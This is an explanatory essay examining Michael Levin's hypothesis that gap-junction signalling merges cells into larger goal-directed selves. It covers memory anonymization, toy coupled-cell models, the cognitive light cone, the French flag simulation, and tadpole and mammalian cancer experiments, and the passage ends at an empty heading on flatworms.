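# Michael Levin's gap-junction model of cells merging into larger agents

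## How gap junctions share signals between cells

Michael Levin's gap-junction model is a hypothesis about how many separate cells become one organism, with goals that none of the cells has alone. Levin is a developmental biologist at Tufts University who also trained in computer science. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he proposed that a Self is the set of parts that work towards the same goals. He uses "goal" to mean a set point, the state that a self-correcting system acts to restore, as a thermostat restores a temperature. The definition does not cover consciousness.

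Levin argued that cells merge into a larger agent by passing signals directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next, through protein channels called gap junctions. On his account, the shared signals let a group of cells pursue larger goals than a single cell can, and cancer begins when cells stop sharing signals this way. Both claims depend on what happens to a signal when it crosses a gap junction. Levin's explanation combines standard cell biology with his own interpretation of it.

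### Voltage, ion channels and gap junctions

Every living cell keeps a steady voltage across its membrane, called the resting potential. Pumps in the membrane use energy to push sodium out and bring potassium in. Some of the potassium then leaks back out through ion channels, pores that admit particular ions. Because potassium carries a positive charge, the leak leaves the inside of the cell negative, usually by some tens of millivolts. If sodium channels open, positive charge flows in and the cell becomes less negative, or "depolarizes". This takes milliseconds in nerve cells, but minutes or hours in embryos and regenerating tissue.

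Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, adds chloride and protons to the ions that set a cell's voltage and notes that different sets of channels can produce the same voltage. The voltage therefore reflects the ions' combined effect without showing which channels produced it.

A gap junction connects two touching cells through a channel. Each cell contributes half of the channel, a ring of proteins around a pore, and the two halves dock end to end so that the pore runs through both membranes. Vertebrates build the rings from proteins called connexins. Humans have 21 forms of connexin, according to the neuroscience news outlet The Transmitter. Insects, worms and other invertebrates use innexins, a separate protein family.

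Gap junctions let ions, metabolites and signalling molecules pass between cells only if they are small enough. *Neuroprotective gap-junction-mediated bystander transformations in the adult zebrafish spinal cord after injury*, a study of fish neurons, puts the limit at 1.5 kilodaltons, and many other studies give a similar figure. A dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom. A calcium ion weighs 40 daltons, glucose 180 and ATP, the cell's energy carrier, about 500, so all of them fit. Insulin, a small protein, weighs about 5,800 and does not. The cells that Levin describes as merging therefore physically share only voltage and small molecules, while each keeps its own genes and nearly all its own proteins.

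Gap junctions also open and close, so two connected cells may share nothing at a given moment. Levin likens them to valves for this reason. Many respond to voltage, and in many vertebrate tissues a large rise in calcium or acidity closes them. Cells can also attach phosphate groups to the channels, which affects their assembly and breakdown as well as their opening, according to *Gap junction networks in mushroom bodies participate in visual learning and memory*, a study of the fruit fly brain. The paper reports active gap junctions in about 10% of the neurons studied and says the true figure is probably higher, partly because the dye used to trace connections cannot cross a closed channel.

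### The memory-anonymization argument

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) compares two ways for a signal to reach a cell. In the first, a hormone released by a distant gland binds to a receptor, a protein on the cell's surface. The hormone usually stays outside, but the receptor changes shape and starts a chain of reactions inside the cell. Because the chain starts at the surface, the cell can treat the signal as external and can reduce its response, for example by withdrawing the receptors. Levin concludes that such signals leave the boundary between the cell and its surroundings intact.

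Suppose that damage to a cell sharply raises the calcium inside it. Cells use calcium as an internal messenger, so the rise sets off repairs and other responses. Some of the calcium ions pass through a gap junction directly into the neighboring cell, bypassing its surface receptors. They are identical to the calcium ions already there, so the signal has what Levin calls "no metadata" to mark its origin. The second cell's calcium-sensitive proteins respond as they would if that cell had been injured.

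Levin calls a damage signal that passes through a gap junction a kind of false memory for the second cell, which was not damaged, but a true memory for the pair, because one of them was. He argues that when cells share enough of these signals, it becomes hard for any cell to keep a separate history of its physiological states. The records that might have set one cell's interests against another's merge, and the group can act on a common record.

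Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026), in *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, later called this memory anonymization and credited the idea to Levin's 2022 paper. The 2022 paper described the erasure as "partial", but the 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that the receiving cell "cannot physically distinguish" its own memories from those it receives.

Levin's account of gap junctions has also been extended to prices. A shopper who meets a higher price for bread is affected by it without learning whose hunger raised it, but still knows that the price came from outside. The line between a cell and its neighbour would dissolve only if a signal did not seem to have been sent at all, and the bread example shows only that a signal's sender can be unknown.

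The original argument also calls the memory true "for the group", which assumes that a group of cells can have memories, the very thing the model sets out to explain. Levin can reply that by memory he means a history of physiological states, which a group of cells has as surely as a single cell does. That is fair, but it makes the claim modest, because a heap of sand also has a history of states. The shared record would matter if the group used it to correct something, but the calcium example does not show this.

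### What the physiology allows

Calcium carries no label showing where it came from, whether it arrives through a gap junction or is released in response to a hormone. Many receptors work by causing the cell to produce a small molecule called IP3, which releases calcium from stores inside the cell. Receptors differ from gap junctions because they control which outside signals affect the cell, and because they often start other reactions specific to the hormone alongside the calcium release. Gap junctions give the cell cruder control. It can close them, but while they are open it has little control over which small molecules come through. Levin describes communication through gap junctions as binding on the cell, which seems a sounder way to distinguish it from hormone signaling than calcium's lack of a label.

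Calcium itself spreads poorly from cell to cell. A resting cell holds its free calcium at about 100 nanomolar, roughly ten thousand times below the level outside, and its pumps and binding proteins quickly remove most of any excess, a process called buffering. Calcium that enters through a gap junction may therefore be bound or pumped away before it gets far.

In the zebrafish study, the researchers suspected that neurons increase their coupling after a spinal injury so that cells rich in calretinin, a calcium-binding protein, can absorb surplus calcium from cells without it. About three-quarters of the neurons coupled to a given motor neuron lacked calretinin, and the number of these partners had risen by 66% three days after injury. If the researchers are right, the junction serves more to remove excess calcium than to pass on a signal in this case. The receiving cell neutralizes the calcium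 and need not acquire a false memory of injury.

Waves of calcium often cross whole sheets of cells, and one common route is IP3, a molecule of about 420 daltons that fits through gap junctions. IP3 spreads further than calcium because less in the cell binds it, and when it reaches the next cell, it opens that cell's own calcium stores. This supports Levin's argument because the second cell produces the calcium spike from its own calcium with its own machinery. The spike is therefore harder to distinguish from one that started in that cell than a small inflow of calcium ions from a neighbor would be. Levin's example needs a messenger other than calcium, but his reasoning still applies.

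Calcium waves also commonly spread by another route, which doesn't support Levin's model. Damaged or stretched cells release ATP into the surrounding fluid, and the ATP binds to receptors on nearby cells, raising IP3 and calcium inside them. Under a microscope, the result can look much like a wave passing through gap junctions. By the 2022 paper's distinction, though, the ATP is an outside message, like a hormone, and it can reach cells that are not touching. A calcium wave is therefore not evidence of anonymized sharing until someone has tested how interfering with the junctions affects it.

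*Epithelial Ca2+ waves triggered by enteric neurons heal the gut* reports an experiment of this type in fruit flies. The researchers reduced either Inx2 or Inx7, two innexins, in cells of the gut lining for 24 hours while the gut was recovering from injury. Calcium signals in the lining weakened. Loss of Inx7 also disrupted the junctions that contain Inx2, which suggests that the cells build mixed channels from both. Gap junctions therefore carry, or at least support, a calcium response in living tissue, but the experiment does not show whether calcium or some other small molecule passes through them. The wave starts with a signal from outside the lining, which nerve cells send through acetylcholine receptors, and the junctions then help spread the response among the lining's cells.

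A cell may still be able to tell a neighbour's injury from its own, even though the calcium signal carries no mark of its origin. An injured cell has a torn membrane, leaking contents and a collapsing voltage along with its calcium spike. Its neighbour receives the spike, often later and smaller, but little of the other disruption. One could test the stronger 2026 claim by comparing the genes that switch on in an injured cell with those that switch on in an uninjured neighbour coupled to it. If the two responses were the same, "cannot distinguish" would be a fair description. If they differed consistently, the neighbour would be responding to the injury as one that happened to another cell.

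A calcium spike typically lasts seconds or minutes before pumps clear the calcium. Levin places the false memory in the spike's downstream effects, which may count as memory if the spike changes which genes are active or which channels the cell makes. He also describes an electrical route that needs no new proteins. Many ion channels and gap junctions respond to voltage, so a brief voltage change can shift a cell into a new state that sustains itself. Without some lasting change of this kind, the spike is a memory only in the weak sense that it briefly registers the event that caused it.

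Slime moulds provide a better case of transferable memory, though not through gap junctions. Levin cites experiments in which these large single cells learned to cross bridges containing salt to reach food. The memory was the salt itself, which they had absorbed and stored. When a trained slime mould fused with an untrained one, the habit passed to the untrained one. The shared salt lasts and changes later behaviour, and nothing in it shows which mould first encountered it. Animal tissue has narrow pores and fast-acting pumps, so more evidence is needed to show that the equivalent happens there.

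### Too little sharing and too much

Levin says that to form a larger Self, parts must share enough signals to bind together, but not so many that they become a "homogenous soup" in which no part can do a different job from the rest. He adds that each smaller Self inside a body keeps its own identity only to the extent that it restricts what flows in from its neighbours.

A row of cells shows why there should be a middle range. The illustration is not Levin's, and it is far simpler than any tissue. Let each cell's voltage change according to

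dVᵢ/dt = (Eᵢ − Vᵢ)/T + g(Vᵢ₋₁ − 2Vᵢ + Vᵢ₊₁)

where Vᵢ is the voltage of cell number i, Eᵢ is the resting level it would settle at if left alone, T is the time it takes to recover from a disturbance, and g is the strength of its coupling to the cells on either side. The first term pulls the cell back to its own level. The second pulls it towards the average of its two neighbours. What matters is the product gT, which compares the speed of sharing with the speed of recovery.

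Suppose all the cells have the same resting level, and then something shifts the resting level of one cell by 20 millivolts and keeps it there. Once the row settles, the disturbance shrinks by a constant fraction r from each cell to the next, where r + 1/r = 2 + 1/(gT). For gT = 25 this gives r = 0.82, so the effect falls to a little over a third of its size in five cells. In general, unless coupling is very weak, it fades over about √(gT) cells. In a long row the voltages move by these amounts:

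| gT | Fading distance, in cells | Altered cell | Next cell | Five cells away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 20 mV | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about 1 | 8.9 mV | 3.4 mV | 0.07 mV |
| 25 | about 5 | 2.0 mV | 1.6 mV | 0.7 mV |
| 2,500 | about 50 | 0.20 mV | 0.20 mV | 0.18 mV |

With no coupling, the altered cell keeps its whole disturbance and the other cells' voltages don't change. As coupling grows, the disturbance spreads further and each cell gets less of it, but the shifts along the whole row always add up to 20 millivolts. Levin similarly writes that gap junctions dilute a depolarization while letting a cell's neighbours change its state. At very large g, every cell has nearly the same voltage, and the row behaves as one big cell whose voltage has barely changed.

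The row also makes memory anonymization precise. At gT = 25, a cell may be 2 millivolts above its usual level because its own resting level shifted by 20 millivolts, or because of a 54-millivolt shift in a cell five places away. Its voltage alone is not enough to tell which.

The row as a whole still holds the information, because the voltages slope away from the altered cell. At this coupling, the cell next to it sits about 0.3 millivolts above the next one out, and anything in the tissue that responds to the slope can recover the direction of the source. At gT = 2,500 the same step is about 0.004 millivolts, too small to distinguish from ordinary electrical noise. The coupling that comes closest to erasing ownership therefore also produces the soup. In the middle range, where Levin expects a larger Self, much of the label survives in the pattern across cells, and a tissue would need that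 pattern to build a head at one end and a tail at the other. His 2022 wording, which describes partial erasure, fits this better than his 2026 wording.

In this model, coupling spreads a disturbance along the row but cannot make it last. Once the altered cell's resting level is restored, the total shift along the row dies away over the time T, whatever the value of g. For the row to hold a voltage pattern after its cause has gone, the channels would have to respond to voltage, so that the cells could settle at more than one level.

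## How shared signals are said to produce larger goals

A voltage pattern that outlasts its cause would give a group of cells something to return to after a disturbance. Levin makes the stronger claim that when cells share signals, the group comes to pursue goals larger than any its members had. In 2019 he proposed the cognitive light cone as a measure of the size of goals, to compare those of a cell, an animal and a machine.

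### Measuring an agent by its largest goal

In physics, an event's light cone contains everything that could have affected it, or that it could affect, without a signal traveling faster than light. Levin borrowed the light-cone diagram, putting distance in space on one axis and time on the other, with memory below the present and anticipation above it. He defined an agent's cognitive light cone as the most distant set of events that it "can measure and attempts to regulate".

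Levin gave a tick a very small cone because it senses and acts only on what is next to it and has little memory. A dog remembers a good deal, but Levin thinks nobody could get it to care about something two weeks ahead or several miles away. Human memory spans about a century, and people plan decades ahead and sometimes worry about the eventual death of the sun. These are Levin's estimates, and the diagram has no scoring rules. A tick can wait many months for a host, for instance, and it is unclear whether that counts as a long-term goal.

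By April 2026 the definition of the cone had changed. Lyons and colleagues, with Levin as senior author, define it as the size of the largest goal an agent can actively pursue. They count only the scale of the agent's set points, and exclude the reach of its sensors and effectors. A single cell has a tiny cone because it regulates things like its acidity and food supply, while a regenerating limb has a larger one because it works towards a whole limb.

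Gap junctions could let each cell in a sheet register disturbances fifty cells away while it still defends only its own voltage. The cells would then measure and influence more of the tissue. In his 2019 summary, Levin described the cone as the region in which an agent takes measurements, exerts influence and links events. The cone would have grown by that description, but not by the 2026 definition, because no set point in the sheet would be larger than one cell. The later definition is clearer, but it no longer counts wider sensing as part of the result, so the model has to explain what else produces the larger set point.

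No one seems to have measured a light cone yet. Levin called his diagram semi-quantitative and wrote that it needed much more work before anyone could apply it directly to animals or AI. To measure a cone, an experimenter would have to disturb a system at increasing distances and over increasing periods, and record which disturbances it worked to undo. Even then, the results might not rank agents in a single order. Lyons and colleagues allow the cone to extend through any relevant space, including the possible moves in a chess game. The best chess engines look further ahead in that space than people do, but they have no goals about the room they are in.

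### From wider sensing to a shared set point

Levin starts from the single cell, which keeps its internal conditions within the range it needs to survive. He calls the distance from that range "stress", and he supposes that cells benefit from predicting their surroundings, because surprises are often threats. A cell's least surprising neighbour is a copy of itself, so a cell has a reason to stay beside its offspring. Once gap junctions connect them, a cell in the middle of a tissue also receives signals from the edge, delayed and filtered by the cells in between. All the cells can then respond to events within the same boundary.

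Stress can also spread between cells. A cell whose own conditions are fine becomes stressed because its neighbour is, and it can lower that stress only if the neighbour's problem goes away. The shared stress prompts cells that would otherwise have stayed as they were to change, and the group keeps rearranging itself until the stress subsides. In Levin's account, this is how one cell's error becomes the group's. He wrote in 2019 that as a cell widens what it can measure, it "inevitably becomes part of a bigger self with bigger set points".

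"Inevitably" is too strong, because in the row of coupled cells described earlier, sharing widened what each cell registered, but the only targets were still the cells' own resting levels. Levin adds voltage-sensitive ion channels. If depolarization opens channels that let in more positive charge, a brief push can leave a cell depolarized indefinitely. The cell can then settle at either of two voltage levels, and its current level serves as a record of the direction of the last push.

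A small change to the earlier row shows what this adds. The illustration is again not Levin's. Measure each voltage from the midpoint between the two levels, and choose units that put the levels at −1 and +1. Then let

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ − xᵢ³)/T + g(xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁)

where xᵢ is the voltage of cell number i in these units, and T and g play the same parts as before. The first term now pushes a cell towards whichever level is nearer. With no coupling, every cell keeps its own record. Once gT passes about 0.13, a single cell at +1 among neighbours at −1 can no longer hold out, and they pull it back. A large block of cells can. At gT = 1, twenty adjacent cells switched to +1 stay there, because only those at the ends of the block feel much pull from outside.

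Together, coupling and voltage-sensitive channels erase the records of single cells and preserve patterns that many cells share, which neither does alone. The row also undoes a change to one cell, which makes the shared pattern a set point in Levin's sense. But if something switches twenty cells, the row keeps the new pattern and repairs that one from then on.

Levin's best evidence that tissues have set points on the scale of organs comes from animals that reach the right anatomy by unusual routes. When researchers displaced the facial organs of tadpoles, the eyes and jaws moved along abnormal paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face. A tail grafted onto a salamander's flank slowly turns into a limb. In kidney tubules, about ten cells normally surround the central channel, but when researchers made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around on itself to form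 a channel of the same width. Something in these tissues corrects errors much larger than a cell. But the examples do not show that gap junctions store the target anatomy, and Levin notes that tissues also coordinate through mechanical forces and diffusing chemicals.

### A simulated tissue with a target

Pio-Lopez, Bischof and colleagues (2023), in *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis*, tried to simulate the step from cell goals to tissue goals. They used the French flag problem, a standard problem in developmental biology, in which a flat sheet of cells that starts out all blue must form a blue, a white and a red stripe. The amount of one chemical in a cell determines its colour, which is red below 5 units, white from 5 to 10 and blue above 10. This chemical travels between cells through gap junctions. A second substance, called stress, also spreads between cells.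 It does not determine colour, and the cells could evolve to use it or ignore it.

Every cell runs the same small neural network, which controls its junctions and how much of each substance it sends out. A cell uses energy at every step and dies if it runs out. It receives energy according to how nearly complete its whole stripe is, so its survival depends partly on cells it never touches. An evolutionary algorithm developed these networks over 250 generations with a population of 350, scoring each sheet by the percentage of cells that had the right colour within 100 steps.

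Over 20 runs, the sheets reproduced 94.4% of the flag on average. The sheet described in detail reached 95.1% with four cells wrong, which implies that it had only 81 cells. At step 110, later than any sheet had lived during evolution, the researchers turned two columns of its red stripe white. The sheet restored them in ten steps but left a few stray blue cells elsewhere. When the researchers turned the entire red stripe white, the sheet failed to recover and died. This comes close to measuring a light cone in the way suggested above, because it puts bounds on the size of error that the tissue can correct.

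The programmers supplied the target. They built it into the evolutionary score and the energy rewards. They also gave each cell part of it, since one of the network's 11 inputs is the difference between the size of the cell's own colour group and the size of a finished stripe. The simulation therefore shows that cells with local connections can evolve to reach a large target that already exists, but it doesn't show that sharing creates one. Pio-Lopez and colleagues could fairly answer that natural selection also favours some body plans over others, and that they never assigned any cell its final colour. But then the larger goal comes from selection, and gap junctions are the means of reaching it.

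The evidence on shared stress is weaker than the main example suggests. With stress held at zero, the tissue in that example saw its average score fall to 67.3%, and the cells of its red stripe died. But that tissue was chosen because stress had become a working signal in it. Across ten successful evolved tissues, the average score was 93% with stress and 91.5% without. Only one of the ten needed stress to survive, and three did better without it. When the target was changed partway through development, the tissue that relied on stress scored 89.2%, against an average of 73% for the other nine. This difference is reported as statistically significant, but it is only suggestive because one side of the comparison is a single tissue.

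When left to run for 1,000 steps, the sheets averaged 87.7%. The example sheet drifted from its pattern several times and repaired it without intervention, which the team compared to headless flatworms that regrew heads weeks after healing. None of these tests provides evidence about memory anonymization, because the simulated cells cannot tell where a signal came from and the team did not run a version in which they could. The model also has no voltages, so it doesn't show whether electrical signaling could produce the same results.

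### Selfish cells with a larger Self

Levin says that a cell in a healthy body is exactly as selfish as a bacterium or a cancer cell, but serves a larger Self. He rejects the common description of a body as a society of cells that have given up their own interests. Signals that pass between cells set the boundary of the Self, so the boundary can move within an animal's lifetime. It can also stop expanding partway, as in a teratoma, a tumour that is organized on a larger scale than a cell and may contain teeth, hair and muscle, but never becomes a body.

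In Levin's model, the smaller Selves survive inside the larger one. He describes cells, organs, animals and swarms as each having a light cone, with goals that sometimes conflict, and credits the embryologist Wilhelm Roux with seeing a "struggle of the parts" in embryos. As an example of cells acting as one, Levin cites experiments that disrupt the signals an early embryo uses to tell left from right. Each side then takes on a left or right identity at random, but all the cells on that side take the same one. This coordination is striking, but it does not by itself require a Self, since one signal reaching all the cells at once would have the same effect.

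*Design for an Individual* (2022), by Watson, Levin and Buckley, describes an evolutionary explanation for why parts serve a whole. Once selection acts on whole organisms, it can favour parts that help the organism even when this reduces their own survival and reproduction. For example, a skin cell that dies on schedule leaves no descendants but protects a body that may have them. On Levin's account, the same cell is being selfish on behalf of a Self that includes the rest of the body. Stated this way, the claim can never be wrong, because any sacrifice counts as selfish if the Self is defined broadly enough. The claim can be tested only if researchers can find the Self's boundary without looking at whom the behaviour benefits. Gap junctions offer a way to do that. Cells that have lost their junctions may keep the same genes and evolutionary history, so if their behaviour changes at once,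 selection alone can't explain the change, though it might still explain why cells evolved to behave that way.

The prisoner's dilemma from game theory helps illustrate the larger-Self idea. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual textbook payoffs, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each. If they merge into one player who collects both payoffs, mutual cooperation yields 6, a mixed result 5 and mutual defection 2. The merged player is just as selfish, but it now gets the most by choosing what an onlooker would call cooperation.

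This arithmetic applies only after the merger, so a player cannot use it to decide whether to merge. Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, illustrate the difficulty with a slime mould creeping towards food. Cutting off its leading few millimetres creates two individuals. The small piece can eat the food alone or rejoin the rest. If it rejoins, it stops being a separate player, and the payoffs that guided its choice no longer apply to anyone.

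Shreesha, Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin took up this problem in a 2025 article subtitled "Game Theory With Self-Scaling Players". They extended a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which players occupy positions in space and meet repeatedly, so that players can merge or split as well as cooperate or defect. The number of players therefore depends on how they play. Standard game theory finds the best strategy for a given set of players, so it has no ready way to handle this. Abramsky, Levin and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the mathematics for systems that add and remove selves as they run does not yet exist. Simulations can show what happens under particular rules, but without that mathematics nobody can say in general when merging benefits the players, or whether a result would hold if the payoffs changed.

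### Whether to call cells agents

One can accept the biology and still object to the vocabulary. A thermostat has a set point, and engineers explain it completely without attributing a Self to it. If "goal" only means set point, then "the tissue pursues a goal" only means that the tissue corrects errors, though the wording suggests something more. Some sceptics go further and treat agency as a name for whatever we cannot yet explain causally.

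Levin accepts much of this. He compares his approach to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and aims. Abramsky and colleagues even use the example of the thermostat, which one can describe as intending to keep a room warm without believing that it intends anything. Lyons and colleagues are bolder and write that the self "literally expands" as an embryo develops. This wording is defensible only because Levin defines a Self as a set of parts, which can gain members.

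Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, accept that organisms really are agents but object that computation cannot capture what makes them so. They argue that an algorithm needs a well-defined problem, whereas a living thing must first work out which features of its surroundings matter, because it has to keep building and maintaining itself. The French flag simulation is open to this criticism, since its programmers decided in advance what the cells could sense, what they needed and what counted as success. Levin may be closer to these critics than he seems. Abramsky and colleagues also argue that conventional mathematics and computing struggle with living systems, because such systems rewrite their own rules. The remaining disagreement is that Levin puts simple feedback loops and human minds on one continuous scale, while Jaeger and colleagues see a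 break between machines and living things.

Levin's main defence is that researchers should judge a metaphor by whether it improves prediction and control in new experiments more than other metaphors do. He also says that refusing to see cognition where it would help is as bad an error as seeing it everywhere. The alternatives here are ordinary electrophysiology and control theory, and the row of two-level cells already predicts, without invoking a Self, that a tissue will repair small errors and keep large ones. An experiment supports Levin's vocabulary only if those approaches would have led to a different prediction, or if nobody using them would have thought to try the experiment.

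In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) tried to replace the argument over words with a measurement. They measure intelligence as search efficiency, the base-10 logarithm of the effort blind search would need to reach a result divided by the effort the organism actually used. A score of 2 means the organism used a hundredth of the effort. They apply the measure to amoebae following a chemical trail and to flatworms regrowing heads in a barium solution. The score depends on which result the researcher picks and how the blind search works, and a ball rolling into a valley would also beat a random walk to the bottom, so the score cannot settle what counts as an agent. Comparing the scores of the same tissue with its gap junctions open and with them blocked could still test the gap-junction model.

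Levin has also proposed a much more speculative source for larger goals. In *Ingressing Minds*, a 2025 preprint, he argues that some of the patterns that bodies and minds follow come from a non-physical space rather than from genes or environment. On this view, the patterns exist in that space much as some mathematicians believe truths about numbers do, and they enter the world through physical systems. In the 2019 model, the network of cells stores the larger set point, whereas in the preprint's account, building the network gives the cells access to a pattern that already existed. It is hard to see what experiment could distinguish the two. If altering ion channels changes the shape that a tissue rebuilds, the result fits both accounts, but the 2019 model doesn't require a non-physical space.

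## What experiments show when cells are disconnected

If shared signals make a larger Self, cutting them should shrink it, which is how Levin described cancer in 2019. A cell whose gap junctions shut can no longer sense or influence distant parts of the body, so it treats the rest of the body as surroundings to exploit. Its Self also covers a shorter span of time. Healthy cells maintain organs for decades, often longer than any one cell lives, while a cancer cell may kill its host and itself within a year.

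The model predicts that decoupling normal cells should make them behave like cancer cells even if their genes are undamaged, and that reconnecting cancer cells should restore cooperation even if their mutations remain. Levin wrote that recent experiments in tadpoles had confirmed a role for "real-time bioelectric communication" in cancer, but the experiments he cited manipulated the cells' voltage, not their gap junctions. A cell's voltage can change while its junctions stay open, so these experiments support the model indirectly at best.

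### Changing the voltage of tadpole cells

In *Transmembrane potential of GlyCl-expressing instructor cells induces a neoplastic-like conversion of melanocytes*, Blackiston, Adams and colleagues (2010) depolarized sparsely scattered cells in African clawed frog embryos, using a chloride channel that those cells carry. Pigment cells elsewhere in the body then multiplied too fast, grew long branches and invaded tissues where they do not belong, much as melanoma cells do. Human pigment cells in a dish reacted similarly.

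In *Discovering novel phenotypes with automatically inferred dynamic models* (2017), Lobo, Lobikin and Levin depolarized the same cells with ivermectin, a drug that opens the channel, and 97% of 313 tadpoles converted. Of 258 control animals given only the solvent, 99% stayed normal. Some researchers doubt that ivermectin-treated tadpoles are a good model of melanoma, but the change in the pigment cells is large and reliable.

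The experiment shows that cells can start to behave like cancer cells without a mutation, as Levin's model requires, but not that losing contact with their neighbours causes this. The depolarized cells act on the pigment cells by raising the amount of serotonin outside cells, which is an external message by Levin's own distinction. The pigment cells seem to have responded to a harmful signal from the body, but according to the model they should have stopped receiving its signals.

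Levin also points out that each tadpole converts completely or not at all, and he takes this as a sign that the pigment cells decide as one unit. Serotonin spreading through the whole animal could also produce this all-or-nothing pattern. Lobo and Levin used a computer to search for a signalling network that would reproduce the pattern, and then for a treatment that would break it. The search found a mixture of two drugs and an altered protein, which produced partial conversion in 22% of 167 tadpoles, full conversion in 54% and none in 24%. This was a success for the method, since nobody had seen a partly converted tadpole before. But the model represents each embryo by a single level of conversion, with no separate cells, so it assumes the coordination that Levin wants to explain.

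A second group of experiments examined tumours. In *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, Chernet and Levin (2013) injected embryos with any of four human cancer genes and found that the resulting growths were depolarized, even before they became visible. Adding ion channels that made the cells more negative again reduced the number of growths. In *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis*, Chernet, Adams and colleagues (2016) did the same with channels and pumps that respond to light. About 31% fewer embryos developed tumours than among embryos that carried the same proteins but received no light. When the team switched on the light only after tumours had formed, 31% more of the animals lost them. These effects occurred with the cancer gene still present, which is close to what Levin's model predicts for reconnected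 cells, but the researchers had not reconnected the cells.

The voltage of distant cells matters too. In *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range* (2014), the same two researchers put a cancer gene into one cell of a 16-cell embryo and a potassium channel into a distant one. Depending on the gene and the method, the share of embryos with growths was 29% to 44% lower than in embryos given the cancer gene alone. The team then blocked four routes by which the voltage might act, including gap junctions. Blocking HDAC1, an enzyme that helps switch genes off, reduced the benefit most. The signal that reaches HDAC1 appears to be butyrate, a small molecule made by bacteria living in the tadpole, because antibiotics raised the number of growths by a quarter to a third. This effect is hard to describe as cells merging their insides, since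 the signal passes through bacteria.

### Blocking gap junctions in tadpoles with tumours

In *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos*, Chernet, Fields and Levin (2015) altered the gap junctions directly. They used H7, a defective connexin that disables the channels it joins, and a mutant form of the human cancer gene KRAS. They injected H7 when the embryo had two cells and KRAS when it had 16, so they could block junctions in the half of the body where the tumour would grow, in the opposite half, or in both. Control embryos received only KRAS.

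| Where H7 blocked junctions | Embryos with tumours |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 35% |
| The tumour's half | about 28% |
| The opposite half | about 19% |
| Both halves | about 29% |

Blocking gap junctions reduced tumours in every arrangement. To increase coupling, the researchers added a connexin whose channels stay open. This raised the share of embryos with tumours by 6 to 11 percentage points when they added it to the half opposite the tumour or throughout the embryo, but made no significant difference when they added it only to the tumour's half. The team wrote that they "were surprised", since earlier work had linked cancer to the loss of gap junctions.

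The tumour cells still shared small molecules with the healthy tissue around them. The researchers injected the cancer gene together with two dyes, one small enough to pass through gap junctions and one about twenty times heavier. In all five embryos they examined, the small dye had spread into cells that the large one had not reached.

Levin can reply that H7 did not disconnect the cells completely. The team kept the dose low enough for the embryos to develop normally. That weakens the experiment as a test of full decoupling, but it also means normal cells can lose some of their coupling without reverting to single-cell goals.

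To explain the results, Chernet and colleagues proposed that the left and right halves of the embryo restrain each other's growth through alternating voltage signals. In this model, a half with blocked junctions can't detect the other half's signal, so it strengthens its own, which restrains a tumour on the far side more. They chose the size of these effects after seeing the data, so the model's close fit to the figures above is weak evidence for it. The model also made a new prediction, that H7 would reduce tumours when it was across the left-right axis from the tumour, but would do much less when the two were separated from back to belly. Tumour incidence was 20.5% in the first case and 32.4% in the second, against 35% in controls. If the explanation is right, signals between distant cells hold tumours back, as Levin says, but losing gap junctions can make those signals stronger.

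### Tumours that use gap junctions

Evidence from mammals seems more favourable to the prediction. Chernet and colleagues cite mice bred without one connexin, which developed spontaneous liver tumours 25 times as often as normal mice. Many human tumours also make less connexin than the tissue they came from. In the 1990s, researchers put connexin genes back into human breast cancer cells and found that the cells behaved less like cancer. But connexins can slow a cell's growth even when they form no working channels, so these experiments do not show that the cells improved because they were sharing signals again.

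Other tumours depend on coupling. In 2015 Osswald and colleagues put cells from human gliomas, a type of brain cancer, into the brains of mice and watched them for months through a window in the skull. The cells grew long, thin tubes, which gap junctions joined into a network that carried calcium waves. After radiotherapy, the connected cells survived better than the unconnected ones. The network probably helps by spreading a damaging rise in calcium over many cells, as the neurons of the injured zebrafish may do.

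Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that breast and lung cancer cells that have spread to the brain form gap junctions with astrocytes, the brain's support cells. The cancer cells pass a small molecule called cGAMP to the astrocytes through these junctions. Cells make cGAMP when they detect DNA loose inside them, which is often a sign of a virus. The astrocytes respond by releasing inflammatory proteins, which help the tumour grow and resist chemotherapy. Two drugs that interfere with gap junctions slowed the growth of these tumours in mice, and doctors in Germany have begun an early trial of one of them, meclofenamate, for glioma. This treatment disconnects cells, whereas Levin's model suggests treating cancer by reconnecting them.

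The cGAMP result is also the best example so far of memory anonymization. An astrocyte that receives the molecule reacts as if it had found the stray DNA itself, which is a false memory in Levin's sense. But the cancer cell and the astrocyte do not come to share a goal. The cancer cell gets the astrocyte to serve it, whereas on Levin's account the cancer cell should be drawn into serving the brain, because the astrocyte already belongs to a large, well-connected network of healthy cells.

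Cancer researchers now generally hold that connexins can restrain a tumour or help it, depending on the tissue and the stage of the disease. Melanoma cells have little of one connexin while they remain in the skin, and make more once they start to spread. Levin's group accepts that cancer cells can cooperate. The 2015 tadpole paper says that some tumours benefit from coupling, and Levin noted in 2019 that some biologists regard a tumour as a separate organ that can recruit other cells. Under his definitions, he could therefore call the glioma network a medium-sized Self whose goals conflict with the body's. But if isolated cancer cells are a shrunken Self and connected ones a rival Self, the model fits every tumour. To be useful here, it would have to predict which connections make a cell serve the body.

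### Flatworms that grow a second head

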